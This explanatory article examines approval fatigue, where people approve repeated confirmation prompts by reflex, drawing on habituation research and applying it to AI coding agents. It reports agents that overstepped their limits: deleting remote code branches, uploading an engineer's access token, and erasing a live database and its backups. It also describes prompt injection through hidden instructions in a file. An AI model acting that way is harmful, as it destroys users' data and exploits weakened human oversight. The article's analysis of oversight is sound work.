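# Approval fatigue: how repeated confirmation prompts turn human sign-off into a reflex

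## What is approval fatigue?

Approval fatigue is the decline in a person's attention to what they approve as requests for approval accumulate, whatever the cause. It can arise wherever an automated system has to wait for a person's approval before it acts. For example, a software developer might be working with an AI agent, a language model that uses tools to take actions such as running commands or editing files. Before running each command, the agent displays it beside an "approve" button and waits. Over an afternoon the developer approves forty harmless commands, such as listing the files in a folder, running the tests and installing a library. The forty-first would delete a directory that holds the only copy of a customer's data. It appears in the same box and typeface as the rest, and the developer approves it just as fast.

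Each of those boxes is a confirmation prompt, a request for a person to approve or refuse one action before a system carries it out. The sign-off is the recorded approval that allows the action to go ahead. At the end of the afternoon the log holds forty-one sign-offs, all alike, and an auditor who reads it would naturally assume that someone made forty-one decisions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* uses the term "approval fatigue" in this sense. Until August 2026, Claude Code, the company's programming agent, waited by default for the user's approval before it ran a command or changed a file; on most plans, software now decides by default. With so many prompts to click through, the company writes, people "stop paying close attention to what they're approving". The programmer Simon Willison (2026), in *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code*, calls the same thing "confirmation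 fatigue".

The word "fatigue" is slightly misleading, since a well-rested developer can also stop reading prompts. The best-known of several reasons is habituation, a weakening response to a stimulus that repeats without consequence. Researchers have tracked it in brain scans and in everyday computer use.

### Consent, exception and two ways to be wrong

In approval by consent, the system acts only after a person agrees, as with Claude Code's manual permission prompts. In approval by exception, the system acts unless a person objects in time, as when an email program holds each message for ten seconds and sends it unless the user cancels.

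Under consent, an inattentive reviewer still has to click to approve each action, which leaves a sign-off with no decision behind it. If the reviewer falls behind, work stops and a queue builds up, which gives everyone a reason to clear it quickly. Under exception, actions go ahead unless the reviewer intervenes, so they also go ahead when the reviewer is inattentive or hasn't reached them in time.

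A reviewer can make two errors: approve a harmful request (a miss) or refuse a harmless one (a false refusal). The detection rate is the share of harmful requests that the reviewer refuses, and the base rate is the share of all requests that are harmful or wrong. There is a trade-off between the two errors, since a reviewer can eliminate false refusals by approving everything or eliminate misses by refusing everything. Anthropic evaluates the software that can now stand in for the human approver on the same two errors, which it measures as the "false-negative rate" and "false-positive rate".

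The approval rate alone is a poor measure of how carefully people review requests. Suppose that 10 of 1,000 requests are harmful. A careful reviewer who catches nine of the ten, and wrongly refuses 1 percent of the harmless requests, approves about 981. A reviewer who reads nothing approves all 1,000. Their approval rates differ by only about two percentage points, but the first reviewer catches 90 percent of the harmful requests and the second catches none. So Anthropic's report that users accept 93 percent of Claude Code's prompts does not by itself prove that people have stopped reading.

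### Five causes of an unthinking "yes"

The remedy for approval fatigue depends on its cause. WorkOS, a software vendor, distinguishes two possibilities. If attention drains with use, fewer prompts and more breaks should help. If people learn a shortcut through repetition, how much the requests vary matters more. This distinction is sound but incomplete, because at least five causes can lead someone to approve a request by reflex, and each should leave a different pattern in the data.

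Habituation should increase with the number of prompts a person has seen, so reading time and detection rate should fall. Both should recover, at least in part, after a period without prompts. They should also recover when the prompt looks different, because the person has stopped responding to that particular stimulus, not to work in general.

Tiredness comes from long hours, lost sleep and mental load. Like habituation, it lifts after a rest, so recovery after a break doesn't show which of the two was the cause. Tiredness makes a developer worse at everything, including debugging, whereas habituation makes them worse at reviewing prompts. The number of prompts also helps distinguish them. Suppose two developers finish the same eight-hour day, one having seen ten prompts and the other two hundred. They should review the next prompt about equally badly if the cause is tiredness, but the one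 who saw two hundred should do worse if it is habituation.

Automation bias is the tendency to accept a machine's suggestion instead of checking for oneself. It can appear at the first prompt. An experimenter could test for it by showing some reviewers a proposed action with a machine's recommendation, showing others the same action without one, and comparing their first answers. Later answers are weaker evidence because reviewers' trust may grow as the machine keeps being right, and the resulting pattern would look much like habituation.

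Vigilance also falls when problems are rare, because people who expect to find nothing look less hard. In *The Design of Everyday Things*, the cognitive scientist Donald Norman describes how this happens in an oil refinery or a nuclear power plant. Even the best plant always has some faulty parts, and nearly every alarm has a simple explanation, so the maintenance crew adds the fault to a list and carries on. That is usually the correct decision, but one time in a thousand, or in a million, it is wrong, and afterwards everybody wonders how the crew missed such obvious signals. Researchers could test this by holding the number of prompts constant and varying the share that are harmful. Reviewers should detect a higher proportion of the harmful requests when such requests are more common. Truthfully telling reviewers that one request in ten will be harmful should also improve detection immediately,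 without any change to the prompts.

Pressure of time or rank differs from the other four because the person may know that something is wrong. Norman's example is the 1977 collision at Tenerife, which killed 583 people. A KLM Boeing 747 began its takeoff without clearance and struck a Pan American 747 on the same runway. The weather was getting worse and the KLM crew had already waited too long. The first officer raised minor objections, but he was very junior to the captain, one of the airline's most respected pilots. Asking approvers "what did you just approve?" straight afterwards would identify cases like this, because someone who clicked from habit will struggle to answer, while someone who gave way to a superior can describe the problem exactly. The effect of a tight deadline is harder to identify this way, because it can stop people from reading enough to have anything to recall. To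 detect it, the experimenter has to vary the deadline and see whether the detection rate changes.

These causes are hard to separate in real data. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* describes a 2026 test in which paid testers refused about 17 percent of planted dangerous commands early in a session and about 5 percent after fifty or more prompts. The drop is consistent with habituation, and nearly as consistent with tiredness. Neither explains why more than four in five testers missed the command even early on. Possible explanations include automation bias, an expectation that nothing would go wrong, habits from earlier work, and having little to lose.

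### The case for undo

Interface designers debated this long before AI agents existed. Norman's 1983 paper, *Design rules based on analyses of human error*, dealt with slips, in which a person means to do the right thing but does something else. According to O'Reilly's *Well-known User-Interface Design Rules*, one of the paper's rules is that designers should make systems insensitive to errors, because people will make them.

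Norman's best-known remark on confirmations is a joke in which a user tells the computer to delete "my most important file", answers "yes" twice when asked to confirm, and then swears. The joke predates the current edition of the book, and Ray Duncan's 1991 review in Dr. Dobb's Journal quotes an early version. Norman's explanation is that the confirmation arrives just after the person has asked for the action, when they are surest that they want it, and that they are thinking about deleting rather than about the particular file. People often cite him for the idea that users click from habit, but both parts of his explanation would apply even to the first confirmation prompt a person ever met. Duncan's explanation is closer to habit. He writes that the user is already thinking ahead to the next goal and that the replies "verge on the automatic".

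Norman adds two examples from his own experience. If he means to type a capital W but hits the keyboard shortcut for closing a window, the confirmation box surprises him, and he cancels. If he means to close a window of unneeded notes but a different window is active, he expects the box, confirms without reading it, and loses the unsaved work in the other window. On this account, a confirmation works when it surprises the user, which frequent prompts can hardly do.

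A confirmation prompt can fail to catch even a slip if the user was already expecting a prompt. Salon's *Undo me!* (2000) describes how its writer lost the minutes of a board meeting this way. He meant to send a memo from a Palm Pilot to a colleague's device, but chose "Delete Memo" instead of "Beam Memo". He then misread the confirmation as a question about beaming and clicked "OK".

The argument from habit comes from Jef Raskin, who created the Macintosh project at Apple and published *The Humane Interface* in 2000. As Salon summarises it, people who have met a few "Are you sure?" boxes routinely click "OK", even when the box warns that they are about to erase a disk. The box therefore fails to catch their occasional mistakes, while slowing them down the rest of the time. Raskin saw habits as a way to make skilled work fast, not as a fault in the user. In a passage that the technical editor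 Geoff Hart quotes, he says designers should build interfaces "that do not allow habits to cause problems for the user".

Requiring a different key for each confirmation, so that people cannot answer by habit, does not ensure that they reconsider their decision, Jef Raskin argues in *The Humane Interface*. People can form a habit of confirming without bringing the decision back to their "locus of attention", his term for the one thing they are consciously thinking about. An unpredictable key becomes a new locus of attention, and the user may forget to ask whether the original choice was correct. Raskin corrected the passage in May 2000 to make this point sharper. His son Aza Raskin gives an example in *Never Use a Warning When you Mean Undo*, an essay for the web magazine A List Apart. Players of the game Guild Wars had to type a character's name before they could delete the character, and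 he argues that this made them concentrate on the typing.

The two Raskins and Norman therefore preferred undo, which lets the action happen and makes it easy to reverse. When a user deletes a message in Gmail, the program removes it at once and displays an "undo" link, so a careless deletion can be reversed with one more click. The message also stays in the trash in case the user only notices the mistake later.

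Norman and Raskin argue from observation and design experience, and neither tested here how many prompts it takes before a reader stops reading. If Norman is right about timing, prompts should fail from the start, whereas if Raskin is right about habit, they should start well and get worse. Norman's point about timing also doesn't apply well to AI agents. In the opening example, the agent generated the forty-first command without the developer asking for it, so the developer had no fresh decision to be sure about and only wanted to see the task finished.

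Guido van Rossum, the creator of the Python programming language, restates Raskin's case in a short post, *Are Confirmation Dialogs Harmful?* (2005), but objects to its extreme form. Undo is not always possible, as Norman concedes. Several readers of Aza Raskin's essay raised the case of shared documents, where a colleague may have typed something before the user tries to undo a change. *Forgive the User*, from the design guidelines for the GNOME desktop, recommends providing undo wherever possible and asking for confirmation only when an action is very dangerous and nobody can reverse it. Users begin to ignore confirmation boxes that appear often. In *To Confirm is Useless, to Undo Divine*, a 2005 column that Microsoft published, David Platt says the worst confirmations are those for actions the user could reverse anyway, such as moving a file to the Recycle Bin.

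### When nobody can take the action back

The compromise leaves the hardest cases to confirmation prompts. A weapon strike, for example, can't be undone. If a military relies on an officer's approval to stop a wrong strike, a reflexive "yes" removes that safeguard, though the record still shows that the officer gave approval.

A similar failure, with less at stake, occurred in Hawaii in January 2018, when an employee sent the public a false missile alert. According to UXmatters' *Designing with the Mind in Mind* (2020), the Federal Communications Commission criticised the alert software for using the same screens and confirmation wording in drills and real alerts, so every drill was practice in confirming a real one. It also criticised the software for letting a single employee both issue and confirm an alert. The employee believed he was right to send it, so his error was what Norman calls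 a mistake rather than a slip, and confirmation prompts are a weak defence against mistakes.

AI agents fall somewhere in between. Many of their actions are easy to reverse because programmers keep old versions of their files, but others are not. Anthropic's internal incident log includes an agent that deleted branches of code on a remote server after misreading an instruction, and one that uploaded an engineer's access token to a computing cluster. An engineer can cancel a leaked token, but that doesn't undo the disclosure.

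Undo can also fail when somebody needs it. Fortune (2026) reported that the engineer Alexey Grigorev was using Claude Code to update a website when it erased the live system and a database holding years of course data. Rootly's *Hey Claude, where's my database?* recounts that Grigorev had approved the destructive command. He had expected to restore the database from its snapshots, but the command had deleted those too. He recovered the data only because Amazon's cloud service had kept a hidden copy. The incident is not a clear example of approval fatigue, because missing configuration files on a new laptop and a mode that skips permission prompts also contributed.

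## How does a repeated prompt become a reflex?

A confirmation prompt for an irreversible action protects users only if they read it. As prompts repeat, reading tends to decline in stages. The developer in the opening example looks over the first approval box and decides before moving the mouse. After a few more boxes, the brain's visual areas respond less strongly to the familiar shape, and the developer's eyes pause on fewer points within it. The developer also clicks faster, because the button is always in the same place and pressing it always lets the work continue. Eventually, the developer clicks before reading the prompt or without reading it at all.

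Most of the direct measurements of this process come from one group that includes Bonnie Anderson, Anthony Vance, Brock Kirwan and Jeffrey Jenkins, who began the work at Brigham Young University. They studied security warnings rather than approvals of an AI agent's actions, but the two have a lot in common. A security warning also interrupts a task, requires a yes or no, and usually turns out not to matter.

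The first two stages are habituation and the last two are habit, and the difference affects what might help. Vance, Jenkins and colleagues pointed out in *Tuning Out Security Warnings* (2018) that habituation happens without awareness and requires no action, whereas a habit is a learned sequence of acts that a cue triggers and a satisfying result reinforces. Someone who only watched the developer could habituate to the approval box but would never acquire the habit of clicking it. Moving the button would disrupt the habit, but the box would remain almost as familiar.

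According to the 1970 theory behind the group's experiments, the brain forms a model of anything new and automatically compares whatever comes next with that model. The response weakens if the two match, but attention returns if they differ, an effect psychologists call sensitisation.

### A weaker response to the same picture

Repetition suppression is a fall in the brain's response to something a person has already seen. Researchers can measure it with functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which detects changes in blood oxygen that accompany brain activity. A participant in the scanner views a series of images, some of them several times, and the researchers compare the signal at an image's first showing with the signal at later ones. To distinguish habituation from tiredness, they can also mix in images that appear only once. The response to these new images should weaken if the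 participant is getting tired, but stay strong if the participant is habituating to the repeated ones.

Anderson, Kirwan and colleagues (2015), in *How Polymorphic Warnings Reduce Habituation in the Brain*, applied the method to security warnings. Activity in the brain's visual processing centres dropped sharply the second time a warning was shown and kept falling with later showings. *Spotted* (2015), NC State's copy of an Ars Technica news report, adds that the drop was large after 13 showings. The journal version, *From Warning to Wallpaper* (Anderson, Vance and colleagues, 2016), reported scans of 25 people.

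A drop at the second showing suggests that habituation starts long before anyone could be weary of prompts, so cutting their number from forty to ten would not prevent it. But the size of the drop in the scanner's signal, though sharp, does not show how much attention fell. The brain may also respond less to a familiar picture because recognising it takes less effort, just as a driver takes in a stop sign at a glance and still stops.

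Neuroscientists disagree about why the response weakens. One explanation is that the cells that responded the first time need time to recover. The other is that the brain predicts what it is about to see and responds less when the prediction is right. *Repetition of Computer Security Warnings Results in Differential Repetition Suppression Effects* (Kirwan, Bjornn and colleagues, 2020) cites experiments in which suppression varied with how often people expected an image to repeat, although in one experiment this happened only when people paid attention to the image. Both mechanisms probably contribute. To the extent that prediction matters, a prompt is easiest to overlook when it arrives just when the user expects it, which is what Norman noticed when he lost his unsaved work.

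### Five days in the scanner

The early scans covered a single session, so they could not show whether a night's rest undoes the effect. In 2017 Vance, Kirwan and colleagues reported a longer experiment in *What Do We Really Know about How Habituation to Warnings Occurs*. The same experiment forms the first half of the 2018 paper. The researchers recruited 16 people aged 19 to 29 at a large American university, but a scanner fault reduced the group to 15. These participants came in at the same time each day for five days and saw 260 images per session, each for three seconds. Forty warnings each appeared four times a day. Twenty of them always looked the same, and the other twenty looked different each time. The remaining images were pictures of ordinary software, including twenty new ones every day. Participants pressed a button to rate how severe each image's content was.

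An eye tracker recorded the participants' fixations, the pauses between eye movements during which people take in detail. People make fewer fixations on a picture they have seen before, even when they don't consciously recognise it. The participants averaged 9.1 fixations per warning on the first day and 7.35 on the fifth, 19 percent fewer. The time they spent in fixations fell from 2.35 seconds to 2.08, or about 11 percent. In the brain scans, activity in the visual areas also declined with repetition within each day, and activity in the insula, a region deeper in the brain, declined from day to day.

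Vance and colleagues call the week's drop in attention "dramatic", which is too strong for the eye-tracking data. On the last day, participants still looked at each warning for more than two of the three seconds it was shown, even though some warnings had appeared twenty times by then. But participants had been told to rate every image and had almost nothing else to look at. A developer who wants to get back to work has much more reason to look away.

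The participants also kept answering while they looked less. They rated 99.8 percent of the images, so the number of responses did not show the decline in their attention. An approval log similarly records whether people responded, not how carefully they looked.

Attention recovered only partly overnight. On average, people fixated on a warning 0.37 more times at its first showing of the day than at its last showing the day before. Vance and colleagues estimate that each repetition within a day lowered the count by about a quarter of a fixation, or roughly three-quarters over the four showings. The overnight gain was therefore about half of the day's loss, so each day started with less attention than the one before. The proposed explanation is that the brain's model of the warning fades enough overnight for the warning to seem slightly new, but not enough for it to seem unfamiliar.

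Recovery may also shrink from day to day, because each session strengthens the memory. The eye-tracking data supported this. The scans were less clear. They showed recovery in nearly every relevant area on days two to four and none on day five, but no statistically reliable downward trend. Nobody in the experiment went longer than a day without seeing the warnings, so the results don't show whether a weekend or a fortnight's holiday would fully restore an approver's attention.

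The group calls the warnings that changed their look polymorphic warnings. In earlier work it had designed twelve variations and kept the four that best held attention in the scanner. These added a symbol such as an exclamation mark, turned the background red, or made the warning jiggle or zoom in. Within a session, an unchanging warning lost about 0.31 fixations with each repetition and a polymorphic one about 0.20, so changing the look slowed the decline by about a third. The researchers had also expected attention to recover more fully overnight with polymorphic warnings, but found no sign that it did.

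Fifteen people is a small sample, but a pilot study had found such a large effect of repetition that the researchers calculated four participants would be enough to detect it. That justifies the sample size for measuring the general decline, which is well beyond chance. The justification is weaker for the comparison between changing (polymorphic) and unchanging warnings. In the scans, the evidence for a day-to-day advantage of polymorphic warnings comes from two brain regions, with p-values of 0.02 and 0.03.

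### Three weeks of app permissions

A user who looks less at a warning may still make the right decision, since they might recognise it at once and correctly refuse. To test whether decisions get worse, Vance and colleagues ran a field experiment in which students used their own Android phones and met warnings at a more natural rate. The students believed they were helping with a study of how people rank apps. Each weekday for three weeks, they visited an app store, chose three apps from a list of ten, and installed and ranked them. The researchers had built the store but told the students it was independent and said they could not vouch for its apps.

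Before each installation, a warning listed the permissions that the app requested. Most were harmless, such as setting an alarm, but four were risky: charging purchases to the user's credit card, deleting photos, recording from the microphone at any time, and selling web-browsing data. Students had instructions to refuse any app that requested one of these four, and they had to pass a quiz on the list before they began. They also knew that they might lose their course credit if they reviewed too many risky apps. The share of risky warnings that students heeded, by refusing the app, is therefore a detection rate.

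Of 134 students who started, 102 took part long enough to count. They saw 7,248 warnings, or between four and five per student each weekday, and 2,695 of these listed a risky permission. The warning always looked the same for 55 students, while for the other 47 it changed at random among four designs, with a new set of four every four days.

Both groups began by refusing 87 percent of the risky apps. After three weeks, the students with the fixed warning refused 55 percent and those with the changing warning refused 76 percent. Each warning a student had seen lowered the odds of refusing the next risky app by only about 2.7 percent in the fixed group and about 1.2 percent in the changing group. But the average student saw about seventy warnings, and seventy reductions of 2.7 percent are enough to take a refusal rate from just under 90 percent to about 55.

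The design rules out several explanations. The students knew which permissions to refuse, and they still cared about the risk. At the end, they rated their concern at 6 on a seven-point scale for the risky permissions and 2 for the safe ones. Tiredness is unlikely because they saw fewer than five warnings a day. Risky requests made up 37 percent of the total, so detection can fall this far even when such requests are not rare.

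The "cry wolf" effect is harder to rule out. Installing a forbidden app had no consequences, so the students may have learned that the warnings were empty. Vance and colleagues reply that this was true of both groups, yet the students with changing warnings kept refusing most risky apps. That is a good argument that appearance explains the difference between the groups, which was 21 percentage points by the end. But it doesn't explain why refusals in the changing group also fell by 11 points. Those students may have habituated more slowly, correctly inferred that nothing bad would happen, or both.

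It is also unclear why the students' detection rate fell, because the analysis covers only their responses to risky apps. If they had also begun to refuse more harmless apps, they were probably answering carelessly. If they refused almost no harmless apps throughout, they may have just become more willing to say yes. Only the first pattern would show that they had lost track of the warnings' content.

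A break from warnings helped here too. When a student saw a risky warning after at least a day without any, the odds of refusal were about twice as high as otherwise. The evidence is weak, because the estimate is statistically significant only in a one-sided test. As in the scanner experiment, recovery was no greater when the warnings changed.

The participants were students in their early twenties doing an assigned task, and none of the four risky permissions exists in the real Android system. They could lose at most some course credit and, if they believed the story, some privacy. People who approve payments or military strikes have far more at stake, which might keep them attentive for longer. They may also see many more than five requests a day, for much longer than three weeks.

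In BYU Marriott School of Business' *Paying Attention to Notifications* (2018), Anderson says the trick is to vary warnings enough that people pay attention "without being annoyed". Every student whose warnings changed noticed the changes. A three-week study may be too short to show whether users would tolerate the changes for years, or whether a jiggling box would also become familiar.

### The click that comes first

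The field experiment recorded what students decided, but not whether they had read the warning first. In the second experiment of their 2016 paper, Anderson and colleagues tracked the mouse movements of 80 people using their own computers and treated the movements as a sign of attention. People who move quickly across a warning to dismiss it are probably not studying its text. By this measure too, people habituated less to polymorphic warnings than to conventional ones. However, speed is an ambiguous sign, because practised users also move quickly when they have read every word.

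A more direct test is to change the text and see who notices. Vance and colleagues review a 2013 online experiment by Cristian Bravo-Lillo and colleagues, in which people dismissed the same message many times in quick succession before its contents changed. Only 14 percent noticed the change immediately. In a follow-up, showing the message more often cut the share who noticed to a third. Those who missed the change had responded to a box appearing, whatever it said. The rapid repetition makes this an extreme case, but a developer whose agent asks for permission several times a minute is in a similar situation.

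### Are warnings special?

Designers give warnings alarming words and symbols so that people will treat them differently from other windows. In a 2020 study, Kirwan and colleagues tested whether the brain responds to them differently. They scanned 22 people, 18 of them men, as they looked at 20 security warnings and 20 screenshots of ordinary programs such as Word and Excel. Each of these images appeared six times, in random order, and another 20 screenshots appeared only once. Participants pressed a button to say whether each image was common or uncommon in their experience.

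Warnings did get a stronger response than neutral screenshots in three areas towards the front of the brain, even though the researchers had told participants that the warnings were mock-ups. One of these areas was the right anterior insula, which other research links to anxiety and the anticipation of bad events. With repetition, however, the response in these areas weakened at a similar rate for both types of image, and it was still falling at the sixth showing. New screenshots still got a stronger response than the last showing of a repeated image almost everywhere, which makes general tiredness an unlikely cause.

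In parts of the visual system, though, the response to ordinary screenshots started higher and fell faster than the response to warnings. Failing to find a difference among 22 people also doesn't prove that there is none. Still, the results give little support to the idea that a warning's meaning keeps people from getting used to it. People seem to respond to warnings with some extra alarm at first, but that alarm fades with repetition, as the rest of their response does.

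Repetition suppression doesn't depend on anything peculiar to security, so findings about warnings should carry over to other kinds of confirmation prompts. But repetition suppression alone is weak evidence of neglect. If a harmless picture of a spreadsheet produces it too, it shows that the brain has recognised something familiar, which is often useful. Kirwan made a similar point in a talk that Fox School of Business (2017) summarised, saying that habituation is not necessarily bad because the brain has no reason to devote its full resources to everything. Evidence that habituation harms decisions has to come from behaviour, as in the app store.

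One result from the scans hinted more directly at inattention. Activity fell with repetition in most of the affected areas, but it rose in the default mode network, a set of regions that tend to be active when people's minds wander from a task. Kirwan and colleagues suggest that participants' attention was drifting, but they inferred this from brain activity alone, and participants still pressed the button in more than 94 percent of trials.

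### Warnings that people have never seen before

Habituation can spread from a familiar thing to new things that resemble it, which psychologists call generalisation. Software companies deliberately make their dialog boxes look alike so that programs are easy to learn. An approver may therefore tune out the warning for a rare, dangerous request the first time it appears.

In *The Fog of Warnings*, Vance, Eargle and colleagues tested this in 2019 with 600 people recruited online. The participants sorted pictures of Batman into drawings and photographs, with ten seconds for each and a bonus that shrank with every mistake. After each picture, a small notice reported their score, and they had to click "continue" to go on. The notice was designed to look like the box the Firefox browser uses to ask for permission to share the user's location. A different kind of message also appeared, apparently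 triggered by the website the picture came from. Half the participants saw this message after the first picture, before any score notices, and the other half saw it after the fifteenth, when they had already dismissed fourteen notices.

There were four such messages. Two looked much like the score notice: a request to share the user's location and a request to install a browser add-on. The other two, which offered to save a program and to open a spreadsheet containing macros (small programs that can carry malicious code), looked quite different. The odds in the paper translate into these approximate rates of clicking through:

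| Message | Resembles the score notice? | Shown first | Shown after 14 notices |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share location | Yes | 25% | 46% |
| Install add-on | Yes | 25% | 39% |
| Save program | No | 3% | 3% |
| Open spreadsheet with macros | No | 13% | 8% |

Seeing fourteen harmless notices nearly doubled the share of people who agreed to give away their location in a box that was new to them in the task. The result for the add-on is weaker and only just passes a one-sided test. The small drop for the spreadsheet could be due to chance.

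As a check for tiredness, some participants saw a picture of a yellow duck instead of a security message. Those who saw it after fourteen notices responded about as fast as those who saw it before any notices. But people who had seen the notices responded to the location request about 1.1 seconds sooner than people who had not. Tiredness or haste to finish should have changed response times to the duck as well, so neither seems to explain the difference.

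The evidence that resemblance causes the effect is weaker. The four messages differed in what they asked for as well as in how they looked, and a request to save an unknown program was out of place in a task that involved sorting pictures of Batman. A better test would present the same request with two different appearances. Vance and colleagues also treat the save-program message as unaffected by the earlier notices, but their table shows that people responded to it significantly faster after seeing those notices (p = 0.021). A message that resembles the score notice also encourages the same hand movement, so the habit of clicking may have carried over along with the habituation.

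Vance, Eargle and colleagues (2025) followed this up with two field experiments and a scanning study, reported in *The Fog of Warnings*, a journal paper with the same main title. They again found that habituation to everyday notifications carries over to security warnings, and that making warnings look different or require a different response reduces the effect. They also argue that because the process is unconscious, it may affect even people who can tell a warning from a notification when they think about it. A developer who knows that deleting a directory is more dangerous than listing one could still approve both in the same way if the agent asks about them in the same box.

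## Is it irrational to click through prompts that are almost always harmless?

In the brain-scan and app-store studies, an unread warning counts as a lapse of attention. On another view, skipping warnings is a sensible way to save effort, because reading them so rarely helps. Microsoft researcher Cormac Herley made this case in *So Long, And No Thanks for the Externalities* (2009) about security advice in general, from password rules to browser warnings. Security experts often called users lazy for ignoring such advice, but Herley argued that ignoring it was "entirely rational" because following it would burden users more than the attacks did.

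Herley's simplest example is an attack that hits 1 percent of users a year and takes each victim ten hours to clear up. That averages six minutes per user a year, or just under one second a day. Any precaution that takes longer than that uses more time than it saves, even if it stops the attack completely. Phishing, in which criminals use fake websites to steal passwords, affected about 0.37 percent of users a year by his estimate. At ten hours per victim, that averages 2.2 minutes per user. Checking web addresses for a minute a day would take 365 minutes a year, or 164 times as long.

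Among Herley's examples, the certificate warning is the most like a confirmation prompt. A certificate is a digital document that lets a browser check that it has reached the real site. The browser warns the user if the certificate has expired, names a different site or comes from an issuer the browser doesn't trust. Legitimate sites with badly maintained certificates caused almost all of these warnings, and Herley knew of no evidence that a warning had ever saved a user from harm. He concluded that, to a good approximation, every warning was a false alarm.

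Herley's own evidence reveals a gap in this argument. He writes that phishing sites almost never used certificates, because attackers preferred to go without one rather than risk a warning. The warnings may therefore have closed off one method of attack, and a count of the users they rescued would not include that benefit. Herley accepts that browsers still need certificates, but argues that users have only ever known the warnings as an annoyance.

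### When is a prompt worth reading?

Herley's test is that advice does more harm than good unless it costs less than Δp × H, where H is the harm and Δp is how much the advice reduces the chance of suffering it. For a single confirmation prompt, that reduction depends on the chance that the action is harmful (p) and the chance that reading the prompt reveals the harm (d). If c is the cost of reading, then reading is worthwhile when

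p × d × H > c

Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful (p = 0.001) and reading would expose half of the harmful ones (d = 0.5). Reading takes twenty seconds of a developer's time at $60 an hour, so c is about $0.33. If a harmful action would cost $1,000, the expected benefit of reading is 0.001 × 0.5 × $1,000, or $0.50, so the developer should read. At $100, the benefit is only $0.05, and the developer should approve without reading. Reading breaks even when a harmful action would cost about $670.

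The rule helps explain why frightening people about the consequences has so little effect. Herley observes that security advice usually describes the worst case, while users respond to the average one. The worst case is larger by a factor of 1/p, where p is the probability of the loss. When p is one in a thousand, a developer warned of a $1,000 loss should expect to lose about $1 by approving without reading.

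Users can also glance at a prompt instead of reading it in full. A two-second glance costs about three cents of their time, so even with only $100 at stake, it is worthwhile if it would expose a third of the harmful requests.

Herley infers from users' behaviour that they have weighed the trade-off, but habit could produce the same behaviour. In *Dancing Pigs or Externalities?*, Redmiles, Mazurek and Dickerson (2018) tested people's judgement with real money. They invited 150 online workers to use a simulated bank account that held up to $5. Participants learned the risk that a "hack" would empty the account (1, 20 or 50 percent) and how far two-factor authentication, a code sent to their phone at each login, would reduce it, then chose whether to turn it on. The researchers compared the value of the time two-factor authentication took, based on each person's estimated wage, with the money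 it could be expected to save.

About half of the choices were optimal. In the medium-risk conditions, the share was 58 percent the first time people played and 69 percent the second. People did far worse when the risk was lowest, and they tended to stick with their first choice. So they respond to costs and risks, but only roughly, and they respond worst to small risks, the kind most confirmation prompts involve. The researchers had also told them the odds, an advantage that approvers lack.

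### Attention as a common pasture

Herley argues that designers keep adding prompts, though few are worth reading, because they treat users' time as free. He valued an hour from every online adult in the United States at $2.6 billion, and compared the people who write security advice to villagers who overgraze a shared pasture.

Böhme and Grossklags (2011), in *The security cost of cheap user interaction*, developed the idea in economic terms. Attention is scarce, and every false alarm or needless prompt uses some that another program may need. Each one therefore imposes a negative externality, a harm that falls on someone other than the person who causes it. A designer who adds an "Are you sure?" box gets some protection against complaints and bears almost none of the harm. Other designers face the same incentive, so users see more boxes than anyone would have chosen for them. According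 to Redmiles and colleagues, Böhme and Grossklags recommended rationing these interruptions because improving the design of each one would not be enough.

Later writers have applied the idea beyond security. In *Micro Costs*, Brennan-Marquez and Maher (2025) count approval requests among the tiny, incessant demands on attention that they say lawmakers have ignored or dismissed. *No Such Thing as Free Brain Time* (2025) argues for treating attention as a commons, like air or water, and for a Pigouvian tax, which would charge those who capture attention for the harm they do to others.

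The pasture comparison covers only the number of prompts, and the app-store experiment showed that their appearance matters too. The comparison also fits a computer running programs from twenty companies better than it fits an AI agent. When one agent generates all forty prompts in an afternoon, its maker has a commercial reason to show fewer, because annoyed users may leave.

### Where the calculation goes wrong

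Herley's reasoning holds for prompts that are all alike, but real prompts can look alike and still differ enormously in what is at stake. Suppose that 99 of every 100 requests could do $100 of damage and the other could do $100,000, with p and d as before. The average harm is then $1,099, and reading is worth about $0.55 a prompt. Reading costs only $0.33 a prompt, so a developer who can't tell the requests apart should read them all.

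From experience, the developer would learn the opposite. Only one request in 100,000 is both harmful and high-stakes, so a developer who has approved 5,000 has about a 95 percent chance of never having seen one. All the requests they have seen were low-stakes, and skipping the reading was correct for those. If the interface reliably marked the high-stakes requests, the developer could read only those and keep more than 90 percent of the benefit for 1 percent of the effort.

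The person who reads the prompt may also not be the person who gets hurt. In the opening example, the developer spends the twenty seconds and the customer loses the data. If a harmful action costs $1,000 but the approver would bear only a tenth of that, reading is worth $0.05 to the approver and $0.50 to everyone together. Skipping the prompt is then rational for the approver but bad for everyone else, a problem that also arises when programmers review each other's code. Herley's bank customers were in a similar position, because banks refunded almost all their fraud losses. But he found that for phishing, the answer would be the same even if users bore the whole loss. He put annual phishing losses in the United States at $60 million, or 33 cents per user, which is less than three minutes' work at the minimum wage. This result depends on the losses being small, so it would not apply to a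 company's only database or to a weapon strike.

The calculation also has to be repeated when conditions change, and people who approve by reflex don't repeat it. Suppose an attacker hides instructions in a file that the agent reads, and the share of harmful requests rises from one in a thousand to one in twenty. Even with only $100 at stake, reading is now worth $2.50 a prompt, more than seven times its cost. A developer who has stopped reading the prompts can't notice the change, because the evidence is in them. Research on visual search suggests that even people who are still looking adjust slowly. According to CREST's *Detecting rare targets*, people's expectations of how likely a target is depend more on long experience than on recent cases or predictions about what is coming.

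So a policy of not reading can be reasonable when someone adopts it and become reckless later without any further decision on their part.

### What 25 million browser warnings showed

Akhawe and Felt (2013), in *Alice in Warningland*, tested whether users ignore security warnings of every kind, as Herley's paper and the laboratory studies of its time had suggested. They used data on 25,405,944 warnings shown to real users of Chrome and Firefox, mostly in May and June 2013. The browsers recorded whether each user turned back or clicked through to the site. Both browsers have changed a great deal since, so the figures are dated, but few other field studies of warnings have been as large.

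| Warning | Firefox users who clicked through | Chrome users who clicked through |
|---|---|---|
| Malware (the site may infect the computer) | 7.2% | 23.2% |
| Phishing (the site may be a fake) | 9.1% | 18.0% |
| Certificate error | 33.0% | 70.2% |

Most users heeded five of the six warnings, so people do not ignore every warning. In one respect, the pattern is what Herley's argument would predict. Users usually obeyed malware and phishing warnings, which were almost always correct, while Chrome's users usually dismissed certificate warnings, which were often false alarms. But Akhawe and Felt could not tell which certificate warnings were false, so the click-through rate does not show how often users dismissed a real threat. Some of the 70 percent who clicked through made the right decision, and some of the people who turned back lost access to a harmless site.

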